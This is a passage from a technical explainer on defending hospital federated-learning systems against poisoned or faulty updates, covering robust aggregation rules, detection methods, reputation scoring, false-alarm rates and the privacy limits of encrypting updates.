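When every node had similar data and nobody attacked, all of these rules scored at least 97.7%. The accuracy losses in the first column therefore come from differences between honest nodes' data. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the scores in that column correspond to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. This matters for a hospital federation that trains on rare diseases. Before adopting a robust rule, it could run the rule with no attacker and compare the result with FedAvg on each hospital's own patients.

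Bucketing, the proposed fix, shuffles the updates into small groups, or buckets, averages each one and passes the averages to the robust rule. The averages differ less than the original updates did, so the rule is less likely to discard a hospital's contribution. But one bad update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. If one of five hospitals is compromised, buckets of two produce three averages, one of them bad, and three inputs are too few for Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the differences only on average. An unlucky shuffle may not reduce them at all, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

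### The error that no rule can remove

No rule that uses only the updates can reliably distinguish an unusual hospital from an attacker. Suppose the first four hospitals are known to be honest and only the fifth, which sent −0.20, is in doubt. The right answer is 0.042 if the fifth is honest and 0.1025 if it is compromised. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so its safest choice is the midpoint, about 0.072, which is off by 0.030 in both cases. If the fifth hospital had sent −0.50, the possible right answers would have been −0.018 and 0.1025, and the unavoidable error would have doubled to 0.060.

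Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. Let $F_k$ be the average error on node $k$'s records, $F_H$ the mean of these errors over the set $H$ of honest nodes, and $\nabla$ the gradient. They assume a limit $\zeta^2$ on how much the honest nodes disagree, whatever the model's parameters $w$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \|\nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

For any training method, there is then a case in which the final model's error exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times

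$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. More rounds of training do not reduce this. In Yin and colleagues' setting, extra records at each hospital shrink the damage towards zero, but here the gap stays open because the hospitals disagree about the answer itself.

A single limit on disagreement is often unrealistic, because the differences between gradients can keep growing as the model moves away from its best setting. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the assumption fails even for simple linear regression. They replace it with

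$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \|\nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$$

Here $G$ limits how much honest hospitals still disagree at the best shared model, and $B$ limits how fast their disagreement grows away from it. If the error functions are smooth and bowl-shaped, a method can guarantee an excess error of $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{n/f - 2 - B^2}$$

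The first condition lowers the usual limit of one half. With five hospitals, one of them compromised, the last fraction in the error formula is one third when $B^2$ is 0, one half when $B^2$ is 1, and 1 when $B^2$ is 2. When $B^2$ reaches 3, no rule can guarantee anything, even though four of the five hospitals are honest. With eight hospitals, one of them compromised, this happens when $B^2$ reaches 6.

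The proof resembles the case of the unusual hospital. Allouah and colleagues construct two situations that look identical to the server but have different honest nodes, and show that any model must perform badly in at least one. These are worst cases, and real attacks may do less damage. In one of their experiments, seven honest nodes each held a single, different data point and three more nodes attacked, yet a robust method still learned the regression well.

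The gap closes if one model can suit every honest node perfectly, so that $G$ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that very large neural networks typically come close to this, because they can fit all of the training data. Their proof still holds only if the share of bad nodes is small. A shared model may not fit every hospital this well if hospitals label the same finding differently, or if they stop training early to keep the model from memorising records.

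### Checking updates against trusted records

The server can do better if it has information that the attackers did not supply, such as a small set of trusted records. In FLTrust, an early rule of this kind, the server trains its own update on those records. It gives each node's update more weight the more closely its direction matches that of the server's update, and no weight if it points the opposite way. It also rescales every node's update to the length of the server's.

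Kritharakis and colleagues test each node's model on the trusted records, split the scores into a low-error group and a high-error group, and average the models in the low-error group. The method needs only one honest node and an honest server, and it works without knowing how many nodes are bad. However, every node must take part in every round, and honest nodes must have similar data. The split starts from the lowest and highest scores, so the node with the highest error is always rejected unless all the scores are equal. Even with no attackers, a federation would therefore exclude at least one hospital in every round, probably the most unusual one.

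Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, avoid a forced split. Their method is called BANT, and some of the team work at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The server tries each update separately and scores it by how much it reduces the error $L$ on the trusted records:

$$s_k = \max\bigl(0,\; L(w_t) - L(w_t + \Delta_k)\bigr)$$

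It then blends the node's share of the total score with its weight from the previous round:

$$a_k^{t} = (1-\beta)\,a_k^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The memory protects an honest node that has one bad round, since even honest updates sometimes raise the error. In the current round, the server leaves out any update with a score of zero. The method requires one test of the model per node on the trusted records.

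In the five-hospital example, suppose the parameter is at 0.50, the trusted records fit best at 0.60, and the error is the squared distance from 0.60. If BANT uses only the current round's scores, it gives the update of −1.50 no weight and returns 0.1025, the mean of the honest updates. If the malicious update is the subtler 0.05 instead, it reduces the error slightly, so it keeps some weight and the result falls to 0.094.

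BANT gives the honest update of −0.20 no weight. Even if the trusted records represented all five hospitals equally, the best-fitting value would be 0.542, and −0.20 would still move the parameter the wrong way. If all the trusted records came from the unusual hospital, the best-fitting value would be 0.30, and BANT would reject the other four hospitals' updates and return −0.20. The choice of trusted records can therefore affect the result more than any one hospital's update.

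BANT needs only one honest node, and the set of bad nodes can change from round to round. But it also assumes an honest server, suitable trusted records and a limit on how much honest nodes differ. Longer training cannot remove two errors, one that grows with the differences between honest nodes and one that shrinks as the set of trusted records grows. The proof covers only bowl-shaped error functions, which excludes neural networks. A variant called AutoBANT, whose proof extends to neural networks, looks for the mixture of updates that works best on the trusted records.

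Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on private heart recordings (ECGs) from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public collection as the trusted set. Their main score for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, combines the share of cases found with the share of healthy people correctly cleared. With no attack, plain averaging scored 0.956 and BANT 0.953. When three of the five hospitals trained on flipped labels, plain averaging fell to 0.262, while BANT scored 0.956 and FLTrust 0.952. Without an attack, a round took about 12% longer with BANT than with plain averaging.

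When four of the five hospitals sent a reversed version of the honest average, BANT's main score was still 0.946, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms against the model, fell from 0.830 to 0.676. AutoBANT has the stronger proof, but its F1 score was only 0.276 when labels were flipped, compared with 0.777 for BANT. Molodtsov says in MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) that BANT is "really good in practice" but imperfect in theory. A trusted set of a hundred recordings may be enough for a common heart rhythm but far too small for a rare tumour, which might not appear in it at all.

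An attacker may also harm one group of patients while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed *GuardFed* for this case. It scores each update by its distance from a trusted reference model and by how equally the updated model treats groups such as men and women, then excludes updates that score below a threshold. The server can add synthetic records to a small trusted dataset, but these may not represent patients missing from the original data.

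Trusted records could also help when most hospitals have the same fault, as in the earlier threat model, where five of the eight share faulty export software. A rule that uses trusted slides could still reject those five updates, provided the slides had not passed through the same software.

### When only some nodes take part

Even if fewer than half of a federation's nodes are bad, they can be the majority in a particular round. *New federated learning algorithm enables private, robust, and fast AI development*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives the example of a server that samples three of ten nodes and picks two bad ones. If only those two nodes are bad, the chance of picking both is 8 in 120, or about 7%. Over 100 rounds, this is almost certain to happen at least once. No aggregation rule that uses only the current round's updates is reliable when most of them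 come from bad nodes.

The institute's method, DeMoA, which Otsuka and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, keeps the latest momentum from every node. In each round, the server applies a robust rule to the fresh values from sampled nodes and the stored values from everyone else. Bad nodes therefore remain a minority of what the rule sees. Suppose the server samples each node with probability $p$, and $\alpha$ now stands for the weight of a new gradient $g_k$. The stored momentum $m_k$ then changes as follows:

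$$m_k^{t} = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\,m_k^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_k^{t} & \text{if node } k \text{ takes part} \\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_k^{t-1} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Old values fade gradually, and the nodes send nothing extra, but the server must recognise each node and store a full set of values for it. For ten thousand monitors and a model with a million parameters, this takes about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

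Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA on standard image collections with 25 nodes, five of them bad. On the harder collection, each node had only a 10% chance of taking part in a round. Plain sampling with centred clipping collapsed almost immediately, while DeMoA kept learning and usually reached the best accuracy. DeMoA did poorly when combined with some other robust aggregation rules.

The proof covers a far smaller share of bad nodes than the experiments did. In Otsuka and colleagues' simplified case, that share must stay below $1/(600(1-p))$. With 10% participation ($p = 0.1$), the limit is about 0.19%, or 18 of ten thousand monitors, compared with 20% in the tests. The error caused by differences between nodes also remains, although lower participation does not make it worse. Otsuka and colleagues have not yet tested attacks designed to exploit the stored values.

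### Matching the rule to the federation

For general use, Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping with momentum, or the geometric median with buckets if a suitable clipping limit is hard to find. Their advice is based on digit-recognition experiments, so the choices below are starting points for a federation's own tests. All of these rules normally require the server to read each node's update, except simple clipping, which a node can apply before it sends anything.

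| Federation | No trusted records | Trusted records on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 hospitals | Median, for one bad node; too small for Krum | BANT, with trusted records from every hospital's patient group |
| 5 to 9 hospitals with similar patients | Median or trimmed mean; Krum withstands one bad node at 5, two at 7 and three at 9 | BANT, especially if several sites share a supplier |
| 5 to 9 hospitals with very different patients | Clipping, which gives weaker protection but silences fewer honest sites | AutoBANT, which can mix opposing updates, tested against BANT |
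| 10 to 100 hospitals | Centred clipping with momentum, for up to 10% bad nodes; otherwise the geometric median with buckets of two | BANT; add GuardFed's group checks if unequal treatment is a concern |
| Thousands of devices, sampled each round | DeMoA with centred clipping if the server can identify each device; otherwise simple clipping | BANT on the sampled devices, at the cost of one model test per device |

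## Detecting suspicious updates and devices

Detection is meant to identify the hospital or device behind a bad update, so that the federation can exclude it, lower its weight or send someone to investigate. A robust aggregation rule limits the damage from such an update but doesn't identify which hospital has a broken scanner or an intruder. The federation can look for evidence in five places.

| What to check | Data needed | Who checks | Usual response |
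|---|---|---|---|
| Records before training | The hospital's own records | The hospital | Correct or leave out the records |
| Device behaviour | Logs of network traffic and readings | The hospital or manufacturer | Investigate the device |
| Updates compared with one another | All the updates from a round | The server | Exclude the node or lower its weight |
| Updates tested on held-out cases | Trusted cases | The server | Exclude the node |
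| A node's history over many rounds | A stable identity and stored scores | The server | Lower the node's weight |

The last three checks normally require the server to read individual updates, so they need different methods when encryption hides those updates.

### Checking records before training

Only the hospital can inspect its own records directly, and simple checks there would catch many accidental errors. A median glucose value that falls by a factor of 18 overnight suggests that the units have changed. If the share of images labelled "disease" jumps from 8% to 92%, someone has probably swapped the codes.

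Faulty images are harder to find with a simple rule. One approach uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds strange images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large rebuilding error suggests that something is wrong. *FedAgain* (2026) is a method for identifying kidney stones in endoscope images, where glare and drifting light are common faults. It uses anomaly signals of this kind to help decide how much weight a node gets, not only to discard bad images.

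An autoencoder checks the image but not its label, so a good image with the wrong diagnosis would pass. A fully compromised hospital could also falsely report that its data are clean. Local checks are therefore most useful against faults, and against insiders who can edit records but can't alter the checking software.

### A device monitor that missed most anomalies

Hospitals can also monitor connected devices for unusual traffic or readings. The logs may contain patient data, which is a reason to train the monitor itself by federated learning. But heterogeneity then causes the same problems for the monitor as for any other shared model.

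Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, measured the effect. They divided records of device activity among ten nodes, eight with data from industrial and other connected equipment and two with data from patient monitoring. They trained the same simple classifier twice, once on pooled data and once with 20 rounds of FedAvg. The classifier raised an alarm whenever its score for a trace (a stretch of activity) passed 0.5. Recall is the share of real anomalies it caught.

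| | Centralised training | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all devices | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Recall, medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 |
| AUC, all devices | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Missed anomalies | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |

Recall can fall sharply while AUC stays the same because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three anomalous traces score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and two normal ones score 0.10 and 0.05. Every anomaly ranks above every normal trace, so AUC is 1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, recall is zero because no score reaches the threshold. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch all three anomalies with no false alarms.

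FedAvg also pushed most of the medical devices' anomalous traces below 0.5 while largely preserving the ranking. The AUC on medical devices alone was 0.940, which is lower than the overall figure.

Resetting the threshold improves recall. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities. The curve preserves the order of the scores, so keeping the alarm at 0.5 after scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold on the raw scores. Recall on medical devices rose from 0.290 to 0.990, and missed anomalies fell from 6,753 to 98.

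The cost was a great many false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of normal traces that the detector correctly leaves alone, was 0.607. That second share was therefore

$$2 \times 0.607 - 0.990 = 0.224$$

which means that the detector raised an alarm on about 78% of normal medical traces. This barely affected the headline scores because 95% of the medical test traces were anomalous, and only about 490 were normal. A real ward would have the opposite mix. If 100 of 10,000 traces were anomalous, the recalibrated detector would catch 99 of them and raise about 7,700 false alarms.

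A hospital could choose a threshold between these extremes, and an AUC of 0.940 suggests that a better compromise exists. It would have to set the threshold using its own traces, with a realistic share of anomalies. Centralised training wouldn't remove the problem. The published totals imply that the centralised detector also flagged more than 80% of the normal medical traces, so its recall of 0.995 on the medical data is less impressive than it looks.

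The right threshold also changes as training proceeds. Recall on medical devices was 1.000 in each of the first five rounds, when the detector's scores were identical to those it would get by flagging every medical trace. Recall was 0.904 in round 16, 0.003 in round 19 and 0.290 in round 20. If a federation sets its threshold once and then keeps training, its detector could end up detecting almost nothing.

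Other designs may cope better. *Fed-DTCN* describes a detector for connected devices in general, in which a shared part learns common patterns and a private part at each node learns local ones. The detector's recall on previously unseen attacks stayed above 97% even when nodes held very unequal amounts of data, though that is an easier test than one where almost every trace at some nodes is anomalous.

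An alarm from even a good detector doesn't prove that someone has compromised a device. The medical detector used oxygen saturation and body temperature as well as network traffic, so data from a patient who is getting worse could look much like data from a compromised device.

### Scoring updates against one another

The server can compare the updates in a round without any trusted records. It can measure how far apart they are, compare the angles between them, or see whether they fall into separate clusters. A common way to turn such a measurement into an outlier score is

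$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \text{median}(x)}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}(x)}$$

where $x_k$ is the measurement for node $k$. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which the server finds by taking every value's distance from the median and then the median of those distances. The constant puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data are bell-shaped.

In the five-hospital example (honest updates of 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.11), the compromised hospital's −1.50 scores −54, and any sensible cut-off would flag it. The subtler attacker's 0.05 scores only −1.7, while the unusual honest hospital's −0.20 scores −10. With a cut-off of 3 in either direction, the server accepts the subtler attacker's update and flags the honest hospital's.

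Differences in data across nodes can cause a detector to flag honest updates and miss bad ones. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that bad updates may be easier to identify when nodes have similar data, because the honest updates then cluster more tightly.

Outlier scores can work very well when nodes hold similar data. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, divided 100,000 images of colorectal tissue at random among ten simulated nodes. Their method compares the angles between the nodes' models to give each node an outlier score, sorts the scores and excludes every node above the largest gap. In one test, three nodes trained on images with artefacts such as grease spots and stray blood cells. The method identified all three in every round, with no false alarms, and the shared model reached an accuracy of 93.1%. A clustering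 method did equally well on that test, but it caught only 51% of the bad updates when nodes instead added random noise to their updates.

Like the clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues, the largest-gap rule would exclude at least one hospital in almost every round, even if nothing was wrong. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this because almost every round included bad updates. In one set-up, three nodes were always faulty. In the other, four nodes each had a 75% chance of sending a bad update, so only 0.4% of rounds would be expected to have none. Konstantin and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test on more varied data.

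### Distance-based Outlier Suppression

Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS) lowers the weight of suspicious nodes and never excludes them completely. Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022), in *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*, designed it for hospitals. It needs no trusted records and no estimate of how many nodes are bad. In each round:

1. The server measures the distance between every pair of models in two ways. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them.
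2. Each node now has one row of distances of each kind. An outlier detector called COPOD scores every row by how extreme its values are compared with the other rows.
3. The server averages the node's two scores to get its outlier score, $r_k$.
4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{-r_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j}}$$

5. It uses these weights to average the models.

The exponential makes the weights fall quickly as scores rise. If the four honest hospitals in the running example score 1 and the compromised one scores 5, the compromised hospital's weight drops from 20% to about 0.5%, and the combined update is 0.095, close to the honest mean of 0.1025. As under FedAvg, though, a small weight doesn't cap the damage. If the compromised hospital sent −150 and its score stayed at 5, the combined update would be −0.58. A federation could prevent this by clipping the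 updates before weighting them.

Alkhunaizi and colleagues tested DOS with ten simulated hospitals. In the first experiment, each received an equal share of 191,456 chest X-rays, with a similar mix of 13 findings. The table shows AUC averaged over the 100 rounds of training.

| Rule | No attack | One node flips labels | Two send noise, two flip labels | Four send noise | Four send noise or rescaled models |
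|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DOS | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

DOS was the only rule that stayed at 0.67 or higher throughout, but its results were almost identical to the median's except in the last column, where it did better.

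The second experiment used 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven categories, and this time the mix of categories differed between hospitals. AUC was 0.70 with no attack and between 0.695 and 0.711 with one to five bad nodes out of ten. With six bad nodes, it fell to 0.554, which is consistent with the method's stated requirement that fewer than half of the nodes be bad. With 40% of the nodes bad, AUC fell from 0.725 in a five-node federation to 0.674 in a 40-node federation, which the researchers attribute to slower training.

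Most of these attacks were crude. Random noise and models rescaled by a factor of 100 are easy to spot by their distance from other updates. The researchers also tried one subtler attack, but it was designed to defeat Krum, not DOS. DOS scored 0.65 against it and Krum scored 0.50.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A year later, *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) showed on the same two image collections that distance-based defences fail when bad updates stay within the spread of honest ones. When four of the ten nodes were bad, AUC with the DOS defence fell from 0.71 to 0.44 on the X-rays, which is worse than guessing, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on the skin images.

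*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in defences against backdoors. It tested seven defences on a standard collection of small everyday photographs, with 20 nodes and attacks adapted to each defence. Six failed with one or two malicious nodes, including Krum and norm clipping, which each failed with one. The seventh failed with four.

These are worst-case results, because the attackers knew the defence's exact settings and saw every honest update before sending their own. An intruder at one hospital would normally see only the shared model. Fenaux and colleagues chose such strong attackers, reasoning that a defence that withstands them will also withstand weaker ones.

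One proposal combines two kinds of defence, because neither is enough alone. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work best against updates that differ greatly from the honest ones. Updates that differ only slightly get through, but they also plant a weaker backdoor, which further training on clean data can often remove. The server therefore filters the updates first, then trains the combined model on its own clean examples in the hope of removing any backdoors the filter missed. It limits the size of each training step because unrestricted steps often destroyed the model.

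Three combinations withstood eight malicious nodes out of 20, the largest number tested. Their filters were Krum, Multi-Metrics (which combines three measures of distance) and FLAME (which uses clustering, clipping and added noise).

| Filter, followed by clean training | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.5% | 79.6% |

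Without a defence, the attack success rate was almost 100% and accuracy was 83% to 85%. So the combinations help a great deal, though they lower accuracy by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. But a defence counts as successful in this study if it keeps the attack success rate below 50%, and a hospital is unlikely to accept even a model that gives the attacker's answer on a quarter of triggered scans. Attacks that weren't adapted to the defence had success rates of mostly 3% to 4%.

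How well the combination works also depends on the filter. It failed at four malicious nodes with norm clipping and at two with a median-based rule. The clean training set had 2,000 images, slightly fewer than an average node held. A hospital federation might find that many ordinary chest X-rays, but probably not that many images of a rare cancer.

Another approach is to track so many signals that an attacker can't suppress them all. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes FedMAST, which calculates 28 features of each update, including its size, its angle to the others and how its changes are spread across the network's layers. It compares each update with the rest of the round and with previously accepted updates. Its main rule flags a node when at least two of three scores are too high, and a separate rule looks for slow drift across the rounds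 a node takes part in. The server leaves all updates from a suspicious round out of its history, which makes it harder for an attacker to shift the baseline until bad updates look normal.

Under FedMAST, attack success averaged 1.51% and accuracy 94.84% over complete runs of 200 rounds. In one run with an attack adapted to FedMAST, success was 1.53%, compared with 32.84% under FLAME and 99.67% under Multi-Krum. This attacker couldn't see the current honest updates or the server's history, so the test was easier for the defence than the one in *Hammer and Anvil*. The same researchers designed the defence and the attack. A result from an independent team with a better-informed attacker would be more convincing.

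### Testing updates on trusted cases

If the server has trusted records, it can test each node's model on them. BANT, for example, checks whether each update reduces the error. The server can also examine activity inside the neural network, as Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) did in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*.

They first train a reference model on a public dataset and record the activity in its last hidden layer. A second model, the auditor, learns what normal activity looks like. The server then runs each node's model on public test cases and counts the percentage that the auditor rejects, $h_k$. It excludes the node if

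$$h_k > h_{\text{test}} + |h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|$$

where the two values on the right are the rejection rates for the reference model on its own test and training cases. The gap between them allows for normal variation.

For heart recordings (ECGs), $h_{\text{test}}$ was 15% and the gap was 10 points, so the limit was 25%. Honest devices scored between 9.7% and 22.1%, while the malicious device scored between 47.7% and 100%. The method therefore made no mistakes, but the highest honest score was within three points of the limit. The federation had only three devices, two of them honest, and their data differed modestly. An honest cardiology centre with very unusual patients could easily have scored above 25%.

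Raza and colleagues say the method won't suit rare or fast-changing diseases, because the public data must represent every class. Small amounts of poison can also stay under the limit, and the team didn't test attackers who had adapted to the auditor.

Nodes can also test the shared model, as in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025). If selected nodes find that the model's error has risen too much, the server lowers the reputation of everyone who took part in the previous round. Honest devices regain their reputation in later, successful rounds, while attackers keep appearing in bad ones. This works only if the group of participants changes between rounds. If all eight hospitals take part in every round, they all lose the same amount of reputation and the server cannot tell which one is responsible.

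A less demanding check is to track the training error that each node reports. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a server that looks for sudden changes in this error and gives flagged nodes less weight for several rounds. The check uses neither the nodes' updates nor trusted records. In the experiment, though, the server detected the malicious node because the node manipulated its reported error. A more careful attacker could report a plausible error and still send a bad update.

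### Building up a reputation

A reputation score combines evidence from many rounds, so the server doesn't have to judge a node on one update. The simplest way to use it is to multiply it by the node's number of records. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) sets the weight of node $k$ to

$$a_k = \frac{n_k\, r_k}{\sum_j n_j\, r_j}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of records and $r_k$ is now the node's reputation. If five equal hospitals include four with a reputation of 1 and one with 0.3, the last hospital's weight falls from 20% to 7%. That still isn't enough to neutralise an update of −1.50. The average would be −0.009, so one distrusted hospital would cancel out four trusted ones. If the server first clipped every update to 0.15, the average would be 0.085.

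An attacker's reputation also takes time to fall. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20% of the nodes began attacking in round 10. Their reputations fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest nodes stayed above 0.85. The score was a moving average that kept 90% of its previous value each round, so even a node that scored zero every time would take 12 rounds to fall from 1.0 to below 0.3. That could be most of the training in a short project. The colorectal tissue model in the ASMR experiments, for example, trained for only 12 rounds.

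A slow average prevents an attacker from quickly regaining trust by behaving well, but it also delays a hospital that has repaired its scanner. From a score of 0.28, the hospital would need about 15 perfect rounds to get back to 0.85.

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) scores each node on how consistently it performs, how unusual its updates are and how it behaves over time. The server fully includes trusted nodes, gives suspicious ones partial weight and excludes those with very low scores. Partial weighting is intended partly to protect honest nodes with rare data, which a yes-or-no rule could exclude permanently. The thresholds adjust during training and are more lenient in early rounds, when varied updates are most useful. In tests with 100 nodes on standard image datasets, this approach improved robustness by up to 16% over other methods.

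A node's reputation is only as reliable as the detector it is based on. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulates reputation from the detector's error rates. In each round, the probability of passing is one minus the false positive rate for an honest node and one minus the detection rate for a malicious node. Malicious nodes in one older system kept reputations as high as about 0.85 when the detector was weak and the data varied. The simulation assumes that every honest node has the same chance of a false alarm, which is unlikely among real hospitals.

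### How many false alarms to expect

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but a detector makes a great many decisions. Suppose a federation has 19 honest hospitals and trains for 100 rounds. The expected number of false flags is

$$19 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 19$$

If the errors are independent, the chance that a given honest hospital gets at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

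so about 12 of the 19 would get one. A rule that permanently excludes a hospital after a single flag would remove most of the federation, even if nobody ever attacked it.

Requiring repeated flags reduces false alarms. Suppose the server divides training into blocks of ten rounds and acts only when a hospital gets at least three flags in one block. An honest hospital with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in each round has about a 0.01% chance of reaching three flags in a block. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the rule wrongly catches any of the 19 hospitals is about 2%. A compromised hospital that the detector flags in half of its rounds still has a 95% chance of being caught in the first block.

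Under this rule, however, the compromised hospital would take part in about six rounds, on average, before its third flag. An attacker who knew the rule could also send bad updates in only two rounds of every block. Even if the detector flagged every bad update, the server would never act, and the attacker would have damaged 20 of the 100 rounds.

The more serious problem is the assumption that false flags are independent. A hospital with unusual patients in round 1 will still have them in round 50, so it will keep triggering the detector. Suppose all 19 false flags go to one such hospital. The average error rate is still 1%, but that hospital has a 19% chance of a flag in each round.

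| | Flagged per round | Three or more flags in one block | In any of ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest hospital | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Unusual honest hospital | 19% | 29% | 97% |
| Compromised hospital | 50% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Requiring repeated flags before removing a hospital therefore protects ordinary hospitals from being removed by chance, but the unusual hospital will almost certainly still be removed. A reputation score has the same flaw because it adds up the same repeated mistake.

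A design like FedMAST's could reinforce the mistake, because the server builds its history of what counts as normal from accepted updates with low risk scores. A persistently unusual hospital might then rarely contribute to that history.

Comparing a hospital with its own past would be fairer, because steady differences from other hospitals would no longer count against it. This would catch a scanner that breaks halfway through training, but it would miss a hospital whose records were bad from the first round or an insider who changes the labels slowly.

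*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) recommends filtering more cautiously when nodes differ, limiting the size of updates, and using trusted cases when the differences are large. A hospital federation would therefore clip every update and, if a hospital is flagged repeatedly, inspect its data before excluding the hospital. If staff there find that the labels are correct and the scanner works, the flags are probably due to a group of patients that the model doesn't yet serve well.

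## Encrypting model updates: what it protects and what it does not

Most of the detection methods above require the server to read individual updates, but a server that can read an update can also learn about the patients whose data produced it. Federations therefore often encrypt updates. Encryption protects privacy against several kinds of attacker, but it also hides poisoned updates from these detection methods.

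### What an update can reveal

An update depends on the records that produced it, so an attacker can use it to test guesses about those records, such as whether a particular patient's scans were in the training data. Raggio and colleagues could usually tell whether a patient's scans had been used from the updates in their MRI federation, but not after they added secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

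Gradient inversion is a more ambitious attack that tries to rebuild the records themselves. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the image until that gradient resembles the one the node sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\bigl(\nabla L(x, y),\; g\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the node's gradient, $x$ is the guessed image, $y$ is its label, $L$ is the model's error and $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients.

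Experimental results differ on how well an attacker can reconstruct images from model updates. Truhn, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), in *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis*, rebuilt brain MRI slices after 120 adjustments. Raggio and colleagues ran 30,000 and recovered only coarse anatomy, even with one slice per batch, which makes the attack easier. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested modern image networks and concluded that reconstruction is improbable if the server follows the protocol. But they excluded attackers who have learned what the images generally look like, and knowing that every image is a brain scan gives an attacker a considerable advantage.

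Large batches are usually harder to invert because the gradient mixes many images, as *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) confirms. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) weaken that protection with a newer attack, described in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, that solves for the images directly instead of guessing. They recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 only by observing an honestly trained network. But each node in their tests sent the gradient from a single training step. Hospitals usually take many steps between rounds, which should make exact recovery harder.

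Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project went no further after Sweden's privacy authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that projects assess the risks properly.

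### Encrypting the connection

Every federation should at least encrypt the traffic between its nodes and the server, normally with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. An eavesdropper sees only scrambled data, and the receiver rejects any message altered in transit. In mutual TLS, the server and the node each prove their identity with a digital certificate, so an outsider without one can't join.

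In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) used mutual TLS while training models of cardiovascular risk on Swedish registry data from four counties. Their server accepted connections only from approved internet addresses and checked each node's certificate before letting it take part. The traffic crossed the public internet, and two outside companies ran two of the nodes, but no node was a hospital.

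The server decrypts each update when it arrives, so anyone who controls the server can read them all.

### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

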